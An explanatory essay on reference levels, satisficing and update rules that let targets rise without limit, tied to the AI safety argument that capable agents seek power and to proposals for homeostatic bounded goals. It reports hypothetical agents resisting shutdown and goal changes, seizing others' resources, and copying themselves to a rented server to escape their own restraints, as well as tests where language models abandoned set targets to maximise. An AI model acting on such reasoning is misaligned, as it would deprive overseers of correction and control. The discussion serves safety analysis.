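# Whether a target that keeps rising is still a bounded goal

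## Reference levels, bounded goals and the argument that agents seek power

A reference level, or target, is the value of some quantity that an agent acts to reach or keep. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a computer program or a device as simple as a thermostat. An agent with a target treats some amount as enough, unlike one that wants as much as possible. But many agents' targets rise once they are met. A weightlifter who manages 100 kilograms starts training for 105. A sales team meets its quota and gets a higher one the next year. Such an agent seeks a finite amount at any given time, but the series of targets can still be unbounded.

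The difference matters in practice for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because of a well-known argument that capable agents will seek resources and power almost whatever their goals are. To avoid this, some researchers have proposed goals that include a point at which the agent has enough.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat is the usual example of an agent with a reference level. Someone sets it to 20 °C, and a sensor measures the room's actual temperature, the achieved level. The gap between the two is the error, which the device corrects by heating the room. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the device supplies less heat. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the error that produced it.

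Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, a summary of a psychological theory that treats all behaviour as control of this kind, write the loop as four linear equations and solve them for the steady state. If one unit of everything counts as one degree, their solution comes to

x = (G·r + D) / (1 + G)

Here r is the reference level and x the achieved level. D is the disturbance, which for a room in winter is the temperature it would settle at with no heating. G is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly an error acts back on itself through the heater. Take r = 20 and D = 10. With no feedback (G = 0) the room sits at 10 degrees. With G = 9 it reaches 19, and with G = 99 it reaches 19.9. A strong loop brings the room close to the setting and almost cancels the weather. (The algebra assumes a heater that gives heat in proportion to the error, where most household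 thermostats just switch on and off.)

If the setting r rises to 25 and G stays at 9, the room settles at 23.5 degrees, and the heater has to add 13.5 degrees to the unheated room instead of 9. The wiring is the same, and the 50% increase in heating comes entirely from the change in r. The four equations do not determine r, which enters the loop from outside.

### Loops that set targets for other loops

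In a house, a person sets the reference level r on the thermostat. For living things, Powers and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a higher loop acts by setting the reference levels of lower ones.

The idea came from a puzzle about reflexes. Reflexes such as the knee jerk are control loops in the spinal cord that automatically resist any change in the quantity they control, such as the length of a muscle, so it was unclear how the brain could ever move a leg. The simpler explanation is that the brain changes the reference level and the reflex then moves the leg. Switching the reflexes off and on again would take a good deal of special machinery. The same arrangement repeats at higher levels, where each result is a means to the one above it. A man presses a button to ring a doorbell, and rings the doorbell to get his aunt to open the door.

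The evidence is better for a single control loop than for the upper levels of the hierarchy. In a demonstration by Powers and colleagues, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving mark for one minute. In the run they print, the person's tracking error was 10% of the range over which the mark moved, and a model loop with a delay of about 133 milliseconds matched the person's movements to within 3.6% of that range. This is only one run with fitted parameters, though readers can repeat it at home. They propose the top levels, where the loops are supposed to control things like principles, only tentatively. The tracking task also shows that whether a target is moving depends on which quantity one takes it to be a target for. The mark moves constantly, but the reference level stays at zero because the person is controlling the gap between cursor and mark.

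Moving targets are ordinary in the hierarchy, because every reference level below the top one is adjusted by the loop above it. Suppose a person who feels cold turns the thermostat up a degree at a time. Each time the room reaches the setting, the person raises it again, from 20 to 21 and then to 22. The setting stops rising when the person is warm, because the loop above the thermostat has its own reference level, though someone who watched only the thermostat might expect the rise to continue. A target that goes up by rule whenever the agent reaches it, with no such loop above it, has no higher reference level to stop the rise.

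### Satisficers and maximisers

Economists and decision theorists describe the same contrast in terms of choices. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches its reference level. A maximiser always prefers more of the quantity and picks the option with the highest expected amount, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can choose among three plans, which will yield 90, 110 and 5,000 paperclips. A maximiser takes the plan that yields 5,000. A satisficer with a reference level of 100 rejects the plan that yields 90 but may take either of the others, so it may do exactly what the maximiser does. If its reference level rises to 200, it can accept only the plan that yields 5,000.

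A thermostat that controls a cooler as well as a heater has a stricter target than a satisficer, because its target is two-sided. When it is set to 20 degrees, 25 is as much an error as 15. A satisficer's target is one-sided, so if the target is "at least 100 paperclips", 110 are as good as 100.

### Homeostasis and allostasis

In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps vital quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, stable. When oxygen in the blood drops, sensors signal the brain, breathing speeds up and the oxygen recovers. In the textbook version, the set point (the physiologist's name for a reference level) is fixed, and the body works to keep the quantity near it.

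That version leaves out a good deal. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, points out that blood pressure, insulin secretion and body temperature all vary regularly over the day. Such rhythms are hard to reconcile with one fixed level. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, trace the best-known alternative to Sterling and Eyer, who in 1988 introduced the word allostasis for regulation in which the defended level itself changes to suit the demands on the body. A person may hold a higher blood pressure in stressful surroundings than in calm ones, and the body will defend that higher pressure just as it defended the lower one. Much of this regulation is anticipatory, with the body preparing for a need before it arises.

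Researchers disagree about how much the term "allostasis" adds. Ramsay and Woods note that Cannon never required a fixed set point. He chose "homeo", meaning similar, over "homo", meaning same, and the fixed point came in later with engineers' models. Some physiologists therefore hold that allostasis is a new name for what homeostasis always covered. Ramsay and Woods keep both terms but complain that nobody has given allostasis a clear working definition. The dispute matters little for the study of targets, since both sides accept that a body can defend a level and that the level can shift.

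A reference level can fall as well as rise. Sterling (2012), in *Allostasis*, attributes common high blood pressure to a brain that constantly expects to need more pressure. In response, the kidneys retain salt and water, the vessels tighten and the appetite for salt rises. But he thinks this can be undone. If the demands on the person ease, the brain can lower its forecast, and all these mechanisms relax together.

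A ratchet is a rule that raises the reference level after success and lowers it less, or never, after failure. It is a special case of a shifting level, and a rather unusual one compared with those in physiology. An allostatic level follows expected demand, so it comes down when that demand does, whereas a ratchet goes up after success even though success is no sign that the agent needs more. Sterling does describe one cycle that resembles a ratchet. He suggests that modern life offers fewer kinds of small pleasure, and that people get them with less effort, so each is worth less and people need larger portions for the same satisfaction. In his view, this leads to addiction. He presents the cycle as something gone wrong, and his remedy is to widen the range of pleasures again.

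### Why capable agents might seek power

The argument that agents seek power starts from an agent that has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and some skill at working out which actions serve that goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games, and a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because its future self would then work for something else. It also has a reason to improve its algorithms, because better ones would improve every later game, and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, even if they belong to others, because these help with nearly any project. These aims follow from the robot's goal without being written into it, and they would follow equally from a goal of making paperclips.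 *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

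The list of four has become standard. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives it in much the same form, as does the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who uses decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true.

Proponents of the argument that agents seek power attach conditions to it. The case that an agent will try to survive requires a goal that extends into the future. Bostrom allows that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if it has no easy way to gather them or faces rivals as strong as itself. Bostrom and Everitt et al. also mention agents that gain by changing their own goals, for instance to become a partner whom others can trust to honour a contract.

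Bostrom also qualifies his argument by saying that only final goals need protection, and that an agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. In Powers's hierarchy, the lower reference levels are subgoals, so it isn't strange for them to move. A final goal whose level rises by rule after each success is harder to classify, because the agent has not replaced its goal but is now working for a larger amount.

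### Bounded goals as a remedy

The argument that an agent will acquire resources without limit is easiest to make when the agent can always get more of what it wants. It looks weaker when some amount is enough. An agent that wanted a hundred paperclips and has them has no obvious use for another factory, although Bostrom has argued that even an agent with a goal of 32 paperclips might gather resources to check and recheck its count.

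Roland Pihlakas, who builds safety tests for AI systems on themes from biology and economics, has made the case for bounded goals by way of homeostasis. Organisms, he argues, do not maximise. They keep many quantities within tolerable ranges, and too much of a good thing harms them as surely as too little. He proposes to build AI agents the same way, with several objectives at once, a target for each, and a reward such as

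Reward = −Σ wᵢ · (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the objectives and each weight wᵢ says how much that objective counts. The square does most of the work. Suppose there are two objectives of equal weight. An agent that misses one target by 4 and hits the other exactly scores −16. If it misses both by 2 it scores −8. So neglecting one objective to perfect another is a losing strategy.

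Squaring the error also makes each step towards a target worth less than the last. If the target is 100 paperclips, with a weight of 1, an agent that has 90 gains 19 units of reward from the next clip, because its squared error falls from 100 to 81. At 99 the next clip adds 1 unit, and at 100 it reduces the reward by 1.

Pihlakas therefore expects such an agent to finish its task and then rest, to have little to gain from extreme measures, and to resist less when people want to correct it or switch it off. He grants that some instrumental objectives, such as saving money or guarding against future risks, may have no natural upper limit. For those he relies on diminishing returns, which mean that beyond some point the agent does better to work on something else.

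One critic has replied with the example of an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort mildly unpleasant. The agent will not build a fortress around the bin, because the tiny gain in certainty isn't worth the work. But it could rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy guard the bin without rest. Pihlakas answers that the copy is not free, that the original agent remains responsible for whatever the copy does, and that a properly built copy would weigh all the original's objectives, not just the paperclips. This is a fair description of a well-designed agent, but it is less reassuring about a badly designed one, whose copy may lack the objectives that would restrain it.

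Tests by Pihlakas and his colleagues also give some reason for caution, because a model given a target may not keep to it. They gave language models long-running tasks with homeostatic targets. After a period of success, some of the models began to ignore the targets and maximise a single objective instead. These models usually did not recover, though in some trials the models kept to their targets until the end.

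If an agent respects its target perfectly but the target keeps rising, does the case for bounded goals still hold? Pihlakas considers it an advantage of control theory that set points can change, and his formula works with any target. Suppose the target rises by ten each time the agent reaches it. Once the agent has 100 paperclips, its target becomes 110. The next paperclip, which would have reduced its reward by 1 unit under the old target, now increases it by 19.

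## What "bounded" means when the target moves

Two warehouses open in January, each with a target of 100 crates. One manager wants to hold 100 crates every month. The other raises the target by ten each month, to 110 in February and 210 by December. In the first year, 1,000 crates would be plenty for either manager, and it would remain plenty for the first. The second manager's target passes 1,000 in the eighth year, and it will eventually pass any other number if the rule stays in force.

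Logicians would put the difference down to the order of two phrases, "for every" and "there is", which they call quantifiers:

- For every month t, there is a bound B such that rₜ ≤ B.
- There is a bound B such that, for every month t, rₜ ≤ B.

If the month is chosen first, B can differ from month to month, but if B is chosen first, the same number has to work for every month. Similarly, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. Both warehouses' targets are bounded at each moment, but only the steady target is bounded overall.

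A target that rises every month can still be bounded overall if the increases shrink fast enough. A closing date also bounds it. If the growing warehouse shuts after ten years, its target never exceeds 1,290. Any rule that runs for a finite time has a ceiling like this, though the ceiling may be too high to be reassuring.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar distinction between moral principles. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that people can completely meet a satiable principle, but can always satisfy an insatiable one to a higher degree. Raz counted making people happy as satiable and maximising pleasure as insatiable. The growing warehouse fits neither category well. Its manager can completely meet February's target, which would be impossible if the target were "as many crates as possible", but the job is never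 finished.

### What a surplus is worth

Finding a finite bound for a single month is easy, because the target itself will do. The bound matters only if crates beyond it are worth nothing to the manager, or less than nothing. Plenty of formulas contain a reference level and lack this property. Suppose the target is 100 and the manager can choose among three deliveries, which would leave the warehouse with 90, 110 or 5,000 crates. Four common ways of scoring the result give these values:

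| Shape | Value of holding x crates | 90 | 110 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x − r | −10 | 10 | 4,900 |
| Kinked | (x − r)^0.88 above r; −2.25·(r − x)^0.88 below r | −17 | 7.6 | about 1,770 |
| Capped | the smaller of x and r | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Peaked | −(x − r)² | −100 | −100 | about −24 million |

In the linear case the target does nothing at all. If it rises to 200, the three scores become −110, −90 and 4,800. Each has dropped by 100 and their order is the same. Risk makes no difference, since the expected value of x − r is just the expected value of x, less r. So as long as someone else sets r, it drops out of every choice and the manager is a maximiser. (If the manager's own results feed into r, the subtraction can matter.)

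The kinked shape comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measure value from a reference point and make the curve steeper below it, so a shortfall matters more than a gain of the same size. The numbers in the table are their median estimates from 25 graduate students. The ratio of 2.25 is probably a little high, since Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports a later analysis of 607 estimates with an average of 1.955. With either ratio, gains above the reference point still add value, and the value of each additional gain declines slowly. For someone already a million crates above the target, the next crate is worth about a sixth as much as the first one above it.

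Many human targets seem to be of the kinked kind. Heath, Larrick and Wu, in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999), argue that a person's goal works as a reference point in this sense. Markle and colleagues tested this in *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*. Runners' satisfaction with their times followed the kinked curve around their goal times, and it also jumped at the goal itself. Reaching the goal evidently adds some satisfaction of its own, but a runner with this curve would still rather beat it by ten minutes than by one.

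With a capped value, 5,000 crates are no better than 110. Suvorov and van de Ven simplify the psychology of goal-setting to a single runner who behaves accordingly. She stops at five miles if she planned to run five, and continues to ten if she planned ten.

A stricter version of the cap is all-or-nothing, with a value of 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it. Even this restrains an agent only if the agent knows what the target is. Bordley and LiCalzi, in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that an agent that maximises its chance of meeting an uncertain target T cannot be told apart from an ordinary maximiser of expected utility (utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is). The translation is

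U(x) = P(x ≥ T)

Suppose the manager has to meet customers' demand, does not know it, and thinks every number up to 10,000 equally likely. Then 90 crates have a 0.9% chance of being enough, 110 have a 1.1% chance, and 5,000 have a 50% chance. Despite having a target, the manager prefers more crates all the way to 10,000, exactly as a linear maximiser would. If demand has no upper limit, every further crate slightly raises the chance of having enough, so the utility keeps rising but never exceeds 1. A goal can therefore be unbounded even when its utility is bounded. According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, any bounded utility that never falls as a single quantity grows can be expressed as the chance of meeting an uncertain target, though this can fail when several quantities matter at once.

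A peaked value, such as the squared-error reward for homeostatic agents, falls above the target instead of levelling off as a capped value does. A manager with such a reward would pay to have the extra crates taken away.

A higher target makes the agent want more than before only with the capped and peaked shapes. The linear and kinked managers already wanted the 5,000 crates.

### A sure thousand or a long shot

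The shapes also lead to different choices about risk. Suppose the target is 1,000 and the options are a certain 1,000 or a 1% chance of a million and otherwise nothing.

A linear maximiser takes the gamble because the gamble pays 10,000 on average. For an agent with a capped value, the million is worth no more than 1,000, so the expected value is 10 for the gamble and 1,000 for the sure thing. For an agent with a peaked value, the sure thing scores 0 and the gamble scores about −10 billion, almost entirely because of the 1% chance of winning.

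The kinked agent takes the gamble, as the maximiser does. Measured from a reference point of 1,000, the sure option is worth 0, winning the million is worth about 190,000, and ending up with nothing is worth about −980. Weighting the two outcomes of the gamble by their probabilities gives it a score of roughly +930. Loss aversion would have to be about 4.4, nearly twice the 1992 estimate, to reverse the choice. Tversky and Kahneman also find that people give small probabilities too much weight. On their estimates, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%, which raises the gamble's score to around +9,600. The exact figure is not very reliable, since their subjects were choosing among sums of a few hundred dollars at most. But the increase is consistent with their observation that people often prefer a small chance of a large prize to its average value in cash.

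Some accounts of satisficing favor the cautious option without any calculation. The opening of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of essays edited by Michael Byron, sets out the rule that it is rational to choose any action that guarantees a satisfactory outcome. At a racetrack, someone who is satisfied to go home with the money they brought can decline to bet without working out any horse's chances. Likewise, the rule permits taking the sure 1,000 but not the gamble. This result depends on applying the rule to outcomes. A satisficer that requires only an *average* of at least 1,000 may accept either option, because the gamble's average is ten times that amount.

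The caution can also disappear when the target rises. Suppose the target goes up by 1%, to 1,010, and the safe option still yields 1,000. If the value is the smaller of x and r, the safe option is worth 1,000 and the gamble 10.1, so the agent still chooses the safe option. But if the value is all-or-nothing, the agent that had been the most careful in the example now gambles, because the safe option has no chance of reaching the target and the gamble has a 1% chance.

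### Bounded in name only

The growing warehouse's target eventually exceeds any given number of crates, so in the long run its manager asks for every crate a maximiser would ask for, only later. How much later depends on how fast the target grows. If it rises by ten crates a month, it takes more than 8,300 years to pass a million, which is effectively never. If it grew by 10% a month instead, it would pass a million in just over eight years. A critic can fairly say that any safety comes from the slow pace, not from having a target.

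The same critic can point out that a satisficer may still want a lot. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Satisficing is a way of pursuing an end, in which one stops searching on finding something good enough, while moderation concerns how much one wants. His example of an immoderate satisficer is a person whose goal in life is to be a millionaire by thirty. By the same reasoning, an agent that stops at every target has shown that it satisfices, but not that its wants are moderate. If the rule raises its target past every finite level, its wants are not moderate.

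None of the growing warehouse's stopping points is final, either. Schmidtz borrows a story from the philosopher John Pollock about an immortal who owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so quickly that it is always better to wait one more day, so no day is the best one to drink it. A sensible owner picks a day, say New Year's Eve, and the choice is defensible because the alternative is to wait forever. The owner has to set the limit because nothing about the wine does. The warehouse manager is better off than the immortal, because the manager benefits from each month's crates along the way. But the warehouse's rule has no last month, so someone who wants the growth to end must add a limit to it.

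Schmidtz thinks it is rational to aim higher as higher goals come within reach, but he finds it harder to understand why people should then become dissatisfied with what used to satisfy them. He calls this dissatisfaction potentially tragic because it can leave people unable to see how well their lives are going, and he wonders whether people are unable to aim higher without it. The designer of an artificial agent could in principle raise the level the agent aims for and leave the level that counts as enough unchanged. In a ratchet both levels rise together, so the manager who was content with 100 crates in January counts the same 100 as a failure in February.

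### Enough for now

The reply is that an agent acts on the values it has at the time. In January the manager of the growing warehouse has no use for a 101st crate. If a supplier offers 4,900 more, the manager won't go to any trouble to get them, and won't risk the 100 already in the building for a chance at them. A maximiser always wants more, and the long shot shows how much it will risk to get it. People who fear an agent that will stake everything on getting more therefore have little to fear from the growing warehouse in January, though in February its manager will need ten more crates.

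Schmidtz describes people as dividing their lives into compartments, such as finding a house, doing a job or raising children. Once they have a satisfactory result in one compartment, they stop working on it and spend the time on others where the need is greater. Jay Rosenberg, a philosopher Schmidtz knew, listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%. He bought it, stopped looking, and was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

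Such people do revise their standards. On Schmidtz's account, a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide the standard was too pessimistic and look for something better, while a buyer who has searched for two bad weeks may settle for less. The standard rises or falls with evidence about the market, whereas a ratchet does not fall when the evidence is bad.

Schmidtz himself identifies a weakness in this picture of the contented satisficer. If a seller receives two satisfactory offers for a house at the same moment, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, he argues that the seller cannot justify taking the lower one because it is satisfactory, since the higher one is too. His satisficer stops *searching* at the target but still prefers more when getting more requires no sacrifice, so the value it places on outcomes is not capped. The philosopher Michael Slote disagrees.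 He thinks a person may be modest enough in their wants to turn down the better option without any further reason. *We Are Optimizers* distinguishes an instrumental satisficer, who stops in order to use the time for something else, from a genuine one, who would stop even if the time had no other use. Tucker counts Schmidtz among the philosophers who deny that satisficing is appropriate for a person's global ends, the broad ends that narrower pursuits serve.

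This distinction may matter little for people, who nearly always have something else to do. But if an agent with a single goal would stop at 100 crates only to spend its effort on something else, it has no reason to stop. It can be relied on to stop only if the 101st crate is worth nothing to it, which requires a capped or peaked value.

Rest also has to last long enough to be worthwhile. Schmidtz notes that someone who moved to a better house every month would keep going through the trouble of moving and never enjoy the benefits of the house. The manager of the growing warehouse avoids this problem if finding ten crates takes a morning and leaves the remainder of the month free. If each increase takes the whole month to achieve, the manager is as busy as any maximiser, even though the target is always finite.

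The two positions don't conflict on the facts. The list of targets can be endless, and under each one the manager can still have enough and take no wild risks to get more. But the reply depends on the manager judging January's crates by January's target alone. If the manager knows in January that February's target will be 110, and cares about meeting it, ten more crates are already useful.

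## Rules for raising a target, and which of them grow without limit

The manager of the growing warehouse could follow other rules than adding ten crates a month, and under some of them the target would go up every month and still never pass 120. An update rule takes the present target r and the achieved level x and gives the next target, written r′. To see what the rules do on their own, assume that the manager can meet any target, however high. (Real warehouses fill up, and the target may then stall.)

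### Averaging

In models of learning, the target often moves part of the way towards the latest result:

r′ = r + k(x − r)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the target closes in one round. Game theorists use this rule for players who learn from experience. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), for example, a player's target moves a fixed share of the way towards the payoff that the players' current strategies yield on average.

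A manager who delivers exactly the target leaves no gap, so the target stays where it is. Only a surplus raises it. Suppose the target is 100, k is 0.5 and the warehouse holds 120 crates every month. The target goes from 100 to 110, 115 and 117.5, and it keeps halving its distance from 120 without passing it. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, give the general formula for a result that stays at some level u:

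rₜ = u − (1 − k)ᵗ · (u − r₀)

Here r₀ is the starting target. Because 1 − k is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero and the target approaches u.

If results rise with the target, however, the target can grow without limit. A cautious manager, for example, may always deliver ten crates more than the target. With k = 0.5, the target then rises by five crates every month forever. If the margin is 10% instead, the target rises by 5% a month, which is exponential growth. In both cases the growth comes from the manager's safety margin, since averaging alone adds none.

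An agent can also apply the average to changes in its performance. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), a simulated manager looks for options that promise a required improvement, which is a weighted average of past changes. The model follows the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1955 that targets rise when the search is easy and fall when it is hard, as they do for Schmidtz's house buyers. If the manager requires an improvement of ten crates and gets exactly ten each month, the requirement stays at ten, while the stock goes from 100 to 110 to 120, as in the growing warehouse. The agent's target for improvement is therefore constant, but its target for the level grows without limit. The required improvement can also turn negative. After a month in which performance drops by 30, a manager who gives the latest change half the weight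 goes from requiring a gain of 10 to accepting a drop of 10.

### A fixed raise plus a share of the result

Planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance, according to Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A simple rule of this kind is

r′ = a + b·x

where a is a fixed amount and b is the response, the share of the achieved level that carries over into the next target. Suppose the manager meets each target exactly, so that x = r. The target stops moving where the rule gives back the number it started from, at r = a + b·r, or

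r = a / (1 − b)

With a = 10 and b = 0.8, the limit is 50. A target that starts at 10 rises to 18, 24.4 and 29.5, while one that starts at 100 falls to 90, 82 and 75.6, even though the manager meets it every round. Both approach 50 because the distance to 50 shrinks by a fifth each round.

If b = 1, the rule adds the amount a every round, as with the growing warehouse. If b is above 1, the target grows exponentially. With a = 10 and b = 1.1, a target of 100 rises to 120, 142 and 166 in the first three months and reaches 528 after twelve.

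The target has a ceiling when b is just below 1 and none when b = 1, but it is hard to tell these cases apart by measuring b. With b = 0.99 the ceiling is 1,000 crates, and with b = 0.999 it is 10,000. After twelve months, though, the target with b = 0.99 has reached 202, against 220 with b = 1, and a little noise in the records would hide the difference.

Surpluses also affect the ceiling. If the manager delivers five crates more than each target, the ceiling for b = 0.8 rises from 50 to 70, because each month's surplus feeds into all later targets. If the manager beats each target by 25%, the rule becomes r′ = 10 + 0.8 × 1.25·r = 10 + r, and the target rises by 10 crates every month without limit. A rule with b below 1 therefore keeps the target bounded only if the agent does not regularly beat it by too large a percentage.

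### Personal records

Many people try to beat their best result so far. That gives the rule

r′ = max(r, x)

so the target jumps to any result above it and never comes down. Huang, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal consumption under adjustment costs with respect to multiple reference levels*, use the formula in a model of personal spending, where one of the reference levels is the most the person has ever spent. In older models of spending habits, the reference level is usually a weighted average of past spending.

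If the agent hits the target exactly every time, this rule never raises it. But real results vary. If they follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on the target, with standard deviation s, half of them fall short and leave the target unchanged. The other half exceed it by about 0.8s on average, so the target rises by an average of about 0.4s a round (exactly s/√(2π)). With s = 5 crates, luck alone raises the target by about two crates a month, or 200 in a hundred months, even though the manager never tries to beat it.

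A ratchet that lowers the target after failure, but by less than it raises it after success, still drifts upward, only more slowly. If the target rises by a share p of any surplus and falls by a share q of any shortfall, its average rise is 0.4s(p − q) a round. With p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and s = 5, that is 0.4 crates a month.

If p and q are equal, the rule is ordinary averaging and the target has no drift, since bad months lower it as much as good months raise it, but it still wanders. With k = 0.1 and s = 5, it typically ends up about 5 crates from its starting point after 100 months and about 50 after 10,000. A random walk of this kind eventually passes every level, although the average time to do so is infinite. So even averaging does not strictly bound the target when the agent's results follow it and depend partly on luck.

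All this assumes that results follow the target upwards. Suppose instead that the manager delivers around 100 crates a month whatever the target is, with the same scatter of 5. New records now become rare. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains why with a simple argument about sticks in a random order. If someone shuffles n sticks of different lengths, the last one is the longest with probability 1/n. In the same way, the hundredth month has a 1% chance of being the best so far. Counting the first month as a record, the average number of records in n months is about

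ln n + 0.577

which is 5 in a hundred months, 10 in ten thousand and 14 in a million. This holds for any continuous distribution of results, as long as it does not change.

How far the record climbs does depend on the distribution. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) shows that, for a normal curve, the largest of t results is about √(2 ln t) standard deviations above the mean when t is very large. For smaller t, the true value is a little lower than the formula gives. It is about 2.5 standard deviations after 100 rounds, 3.9 after 10,000 and 4.9 after a million. The manager's record at those three points would be about 113, 119 and 124 crates. If the results had followed the target, the record would have been near 20,100 after 10,000 months.

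The record rises slowly but has no ceiling. It would in principle reach a target of 150, ten standard deviations above the mean, but the manager would wait about 10²³ months for it. With other distributions, the record can rise much faster. Sabhapandit also treats results with a "power-law tail", where extreme values are far more common than on a normal curve. In one such case, the record grows in proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts make it ten times as high. If every result falls between 90 and 110, with all values equally likely, the record gets ever closer to 110 but never passes it.

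An agent that slowly improves is an intermediate case. Wergen reports a proof by Ballerini and Resnick that if the average result rises by a fixed amount each round, the chance of a new record settles at a constant value instead of falling to zero. For the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, an improvement of 0.1 a round makes that chance about 9.5%. The manager whose results scatter around the record itself always has a 50% chance of setting a new record the next month, because each new record raises the level around which later results scatter.

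### Steps that shrink

Instead of reacting to results, a manager may make the raises smaller as time goes on. Take the targets 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, where each raise is half the one before. The raises add up to

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

so the target never passes 120. These are the same numbers that averaging produced when the warehouse always held 120 crates. There the results held the target down, and here the schedule does.

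If the nth raise is 10/n, the targets are 100, 110, 115, 118.3 and 120.8. The first three match the halving schedule, but the fifth already exceeds that schedule's ceiling of 120. These raises also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. After n raises, the sum is roughly 10·(ln n + 0.577), so it takes about 12,400 rounds to add the first 100 crates and about 272 million to add the second 100.

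The formula is the one for the number of records because each record triggers a raise. Suppose the manager delivers around 100 crates whatever the target is, and adds ten to the target whenever a month is the best so far. Month n has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the expected raise that month is 10/n.

If the raises shrink slightly faster than 10/n, the target stays bounded. Raises of 10/n² add up to about 16.4, and raises of 10/n^1.1 add up to about 106. In general, raises of 10/nᵖ have a finite sum if p is greater than 1 and an infinite one if p is 1 or less. Knowing only that the raises are getting smaller is therefore not enough to conclude that the target will stay below any particular level.

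### Comparison with others

People also take their targets from what others achieve. *The evolution of cooperation in the public goods game* (2022) has a formula for this. In a public goods game, players on a network decide whether to contribute to common pots that benefit everyone who shares in them. Each player's target is

target = (own number of neighbours ÷ neighbours' total number of neighbours) × neighbours' total payoff

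A player with 4 neighbours, who have 20 neighbours between them and earn 50 in total, has a target of 10. If the neighbours earn twice as much, the target rises to 20. Since the payoffs in such a game have a maximum, the targets have one too. In earlier models, the target depended only on a player's position in the network or was the same for everyone.

A target based on others' results can keep rising when those results rise because the others' own targets do. Suppose two warehouses start with monthly targets of 100, always meet their targets, and each set the next one at ten more than the other's result. Both targets rise by ten a month, although neither manager has a rule to beat their own past results.

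Each manager might instead aim for a multiple of the rival's latest result, 110% for the first manager and 95% for the second. If both targets start at 100, they become 110 and 95 after one month, then 104.5 and 104.5, then 115 and 99.3. Both grow by 4.5% every two months, because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. The second manager's target therefore grows without limit, even though that manager always aims below the rival's latest result. If the second manager aimed for 80%, the product would be 0.88 and both targets would shrink. The outcome depends on the product of the two multiples, so neither manager can predict their own target from their own rule alone.

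In a larger group, the growth of targets depends on whose results the members try to match. If all members aim for the group's average result and hit it exactly, no target exceeds the highest starting value. If they aim for the group's best result, luck alone raises the targets, and does so faster than for a single agent. The best of ten results lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. With s = 5, a group of ten who each aim for last month's best result gain about 7.7 crates a month, compared with two for a manager who aims only for a personal record.

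One member whose target stays fixed can keep a whole group's targets from rising forever. Suppose nine of ten managers aim for one crate more than the group's average. If the tenth does too, everyone's target rises by one crate a month forever. If the tenth stays at 100, the others approach 110 and stop there, because the average is then 109.

### Caps, resets and decay

The simplest way to bound a target is a cap, a fixed number R that replaces any higher target the rule produces:

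r′ = min(R, what the rule gives)

A cap, R, keeps the target bounded under every rule above, as long as R stays fixed. If someone raises R whenever the target reaches it, the cap becomes a second rising target. Chasparis and colleagues use a cap in a model of players who average their past payoffs. The payoffs are limited, so averaging alone could not take a target above the highest of them. But the model also gives each target an occasional small random push, and the cap prevents a run of upward pushes from carrying it further.

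A reset periodically returns the target to a fixed level. If the growing warehouse's target goes back to 100 every January, it never exceeds 210. But if the intervals between resets keep getting longer, the peaks grow without limit. With resets after one year, then two, then three, the peaks are 210, 330 and 450. A partial reset is less dependable than a full one. If the manager halves the growing warehouse's target each January instead of returning it to 100, the yearly peaks approach 220. But a target that rises by 10% a month grows by a factor of 2.85 from January to December, so even after halving, it is 43% higher each January than the January before.

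Decay pulls the target back a little every round. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) has a rule that consists of nothing else. In each round, the target closes a fixed share w of its distance to an anchor A:

r′ = r + w(A − r)

If the manager moves the target a fraction *w* of the way toward a fixed anchor *A* each round, the target approaches *A*. If the manager also adds *a* crates every round, the target rises toward *A* + *a*/*w*, where the pull toward the anchor cancels the raise. With an anchor of 100 crates and a raise of 10, the ceiling is 200 crates for a pull of 10% and 1,100 for a pull of 1%.

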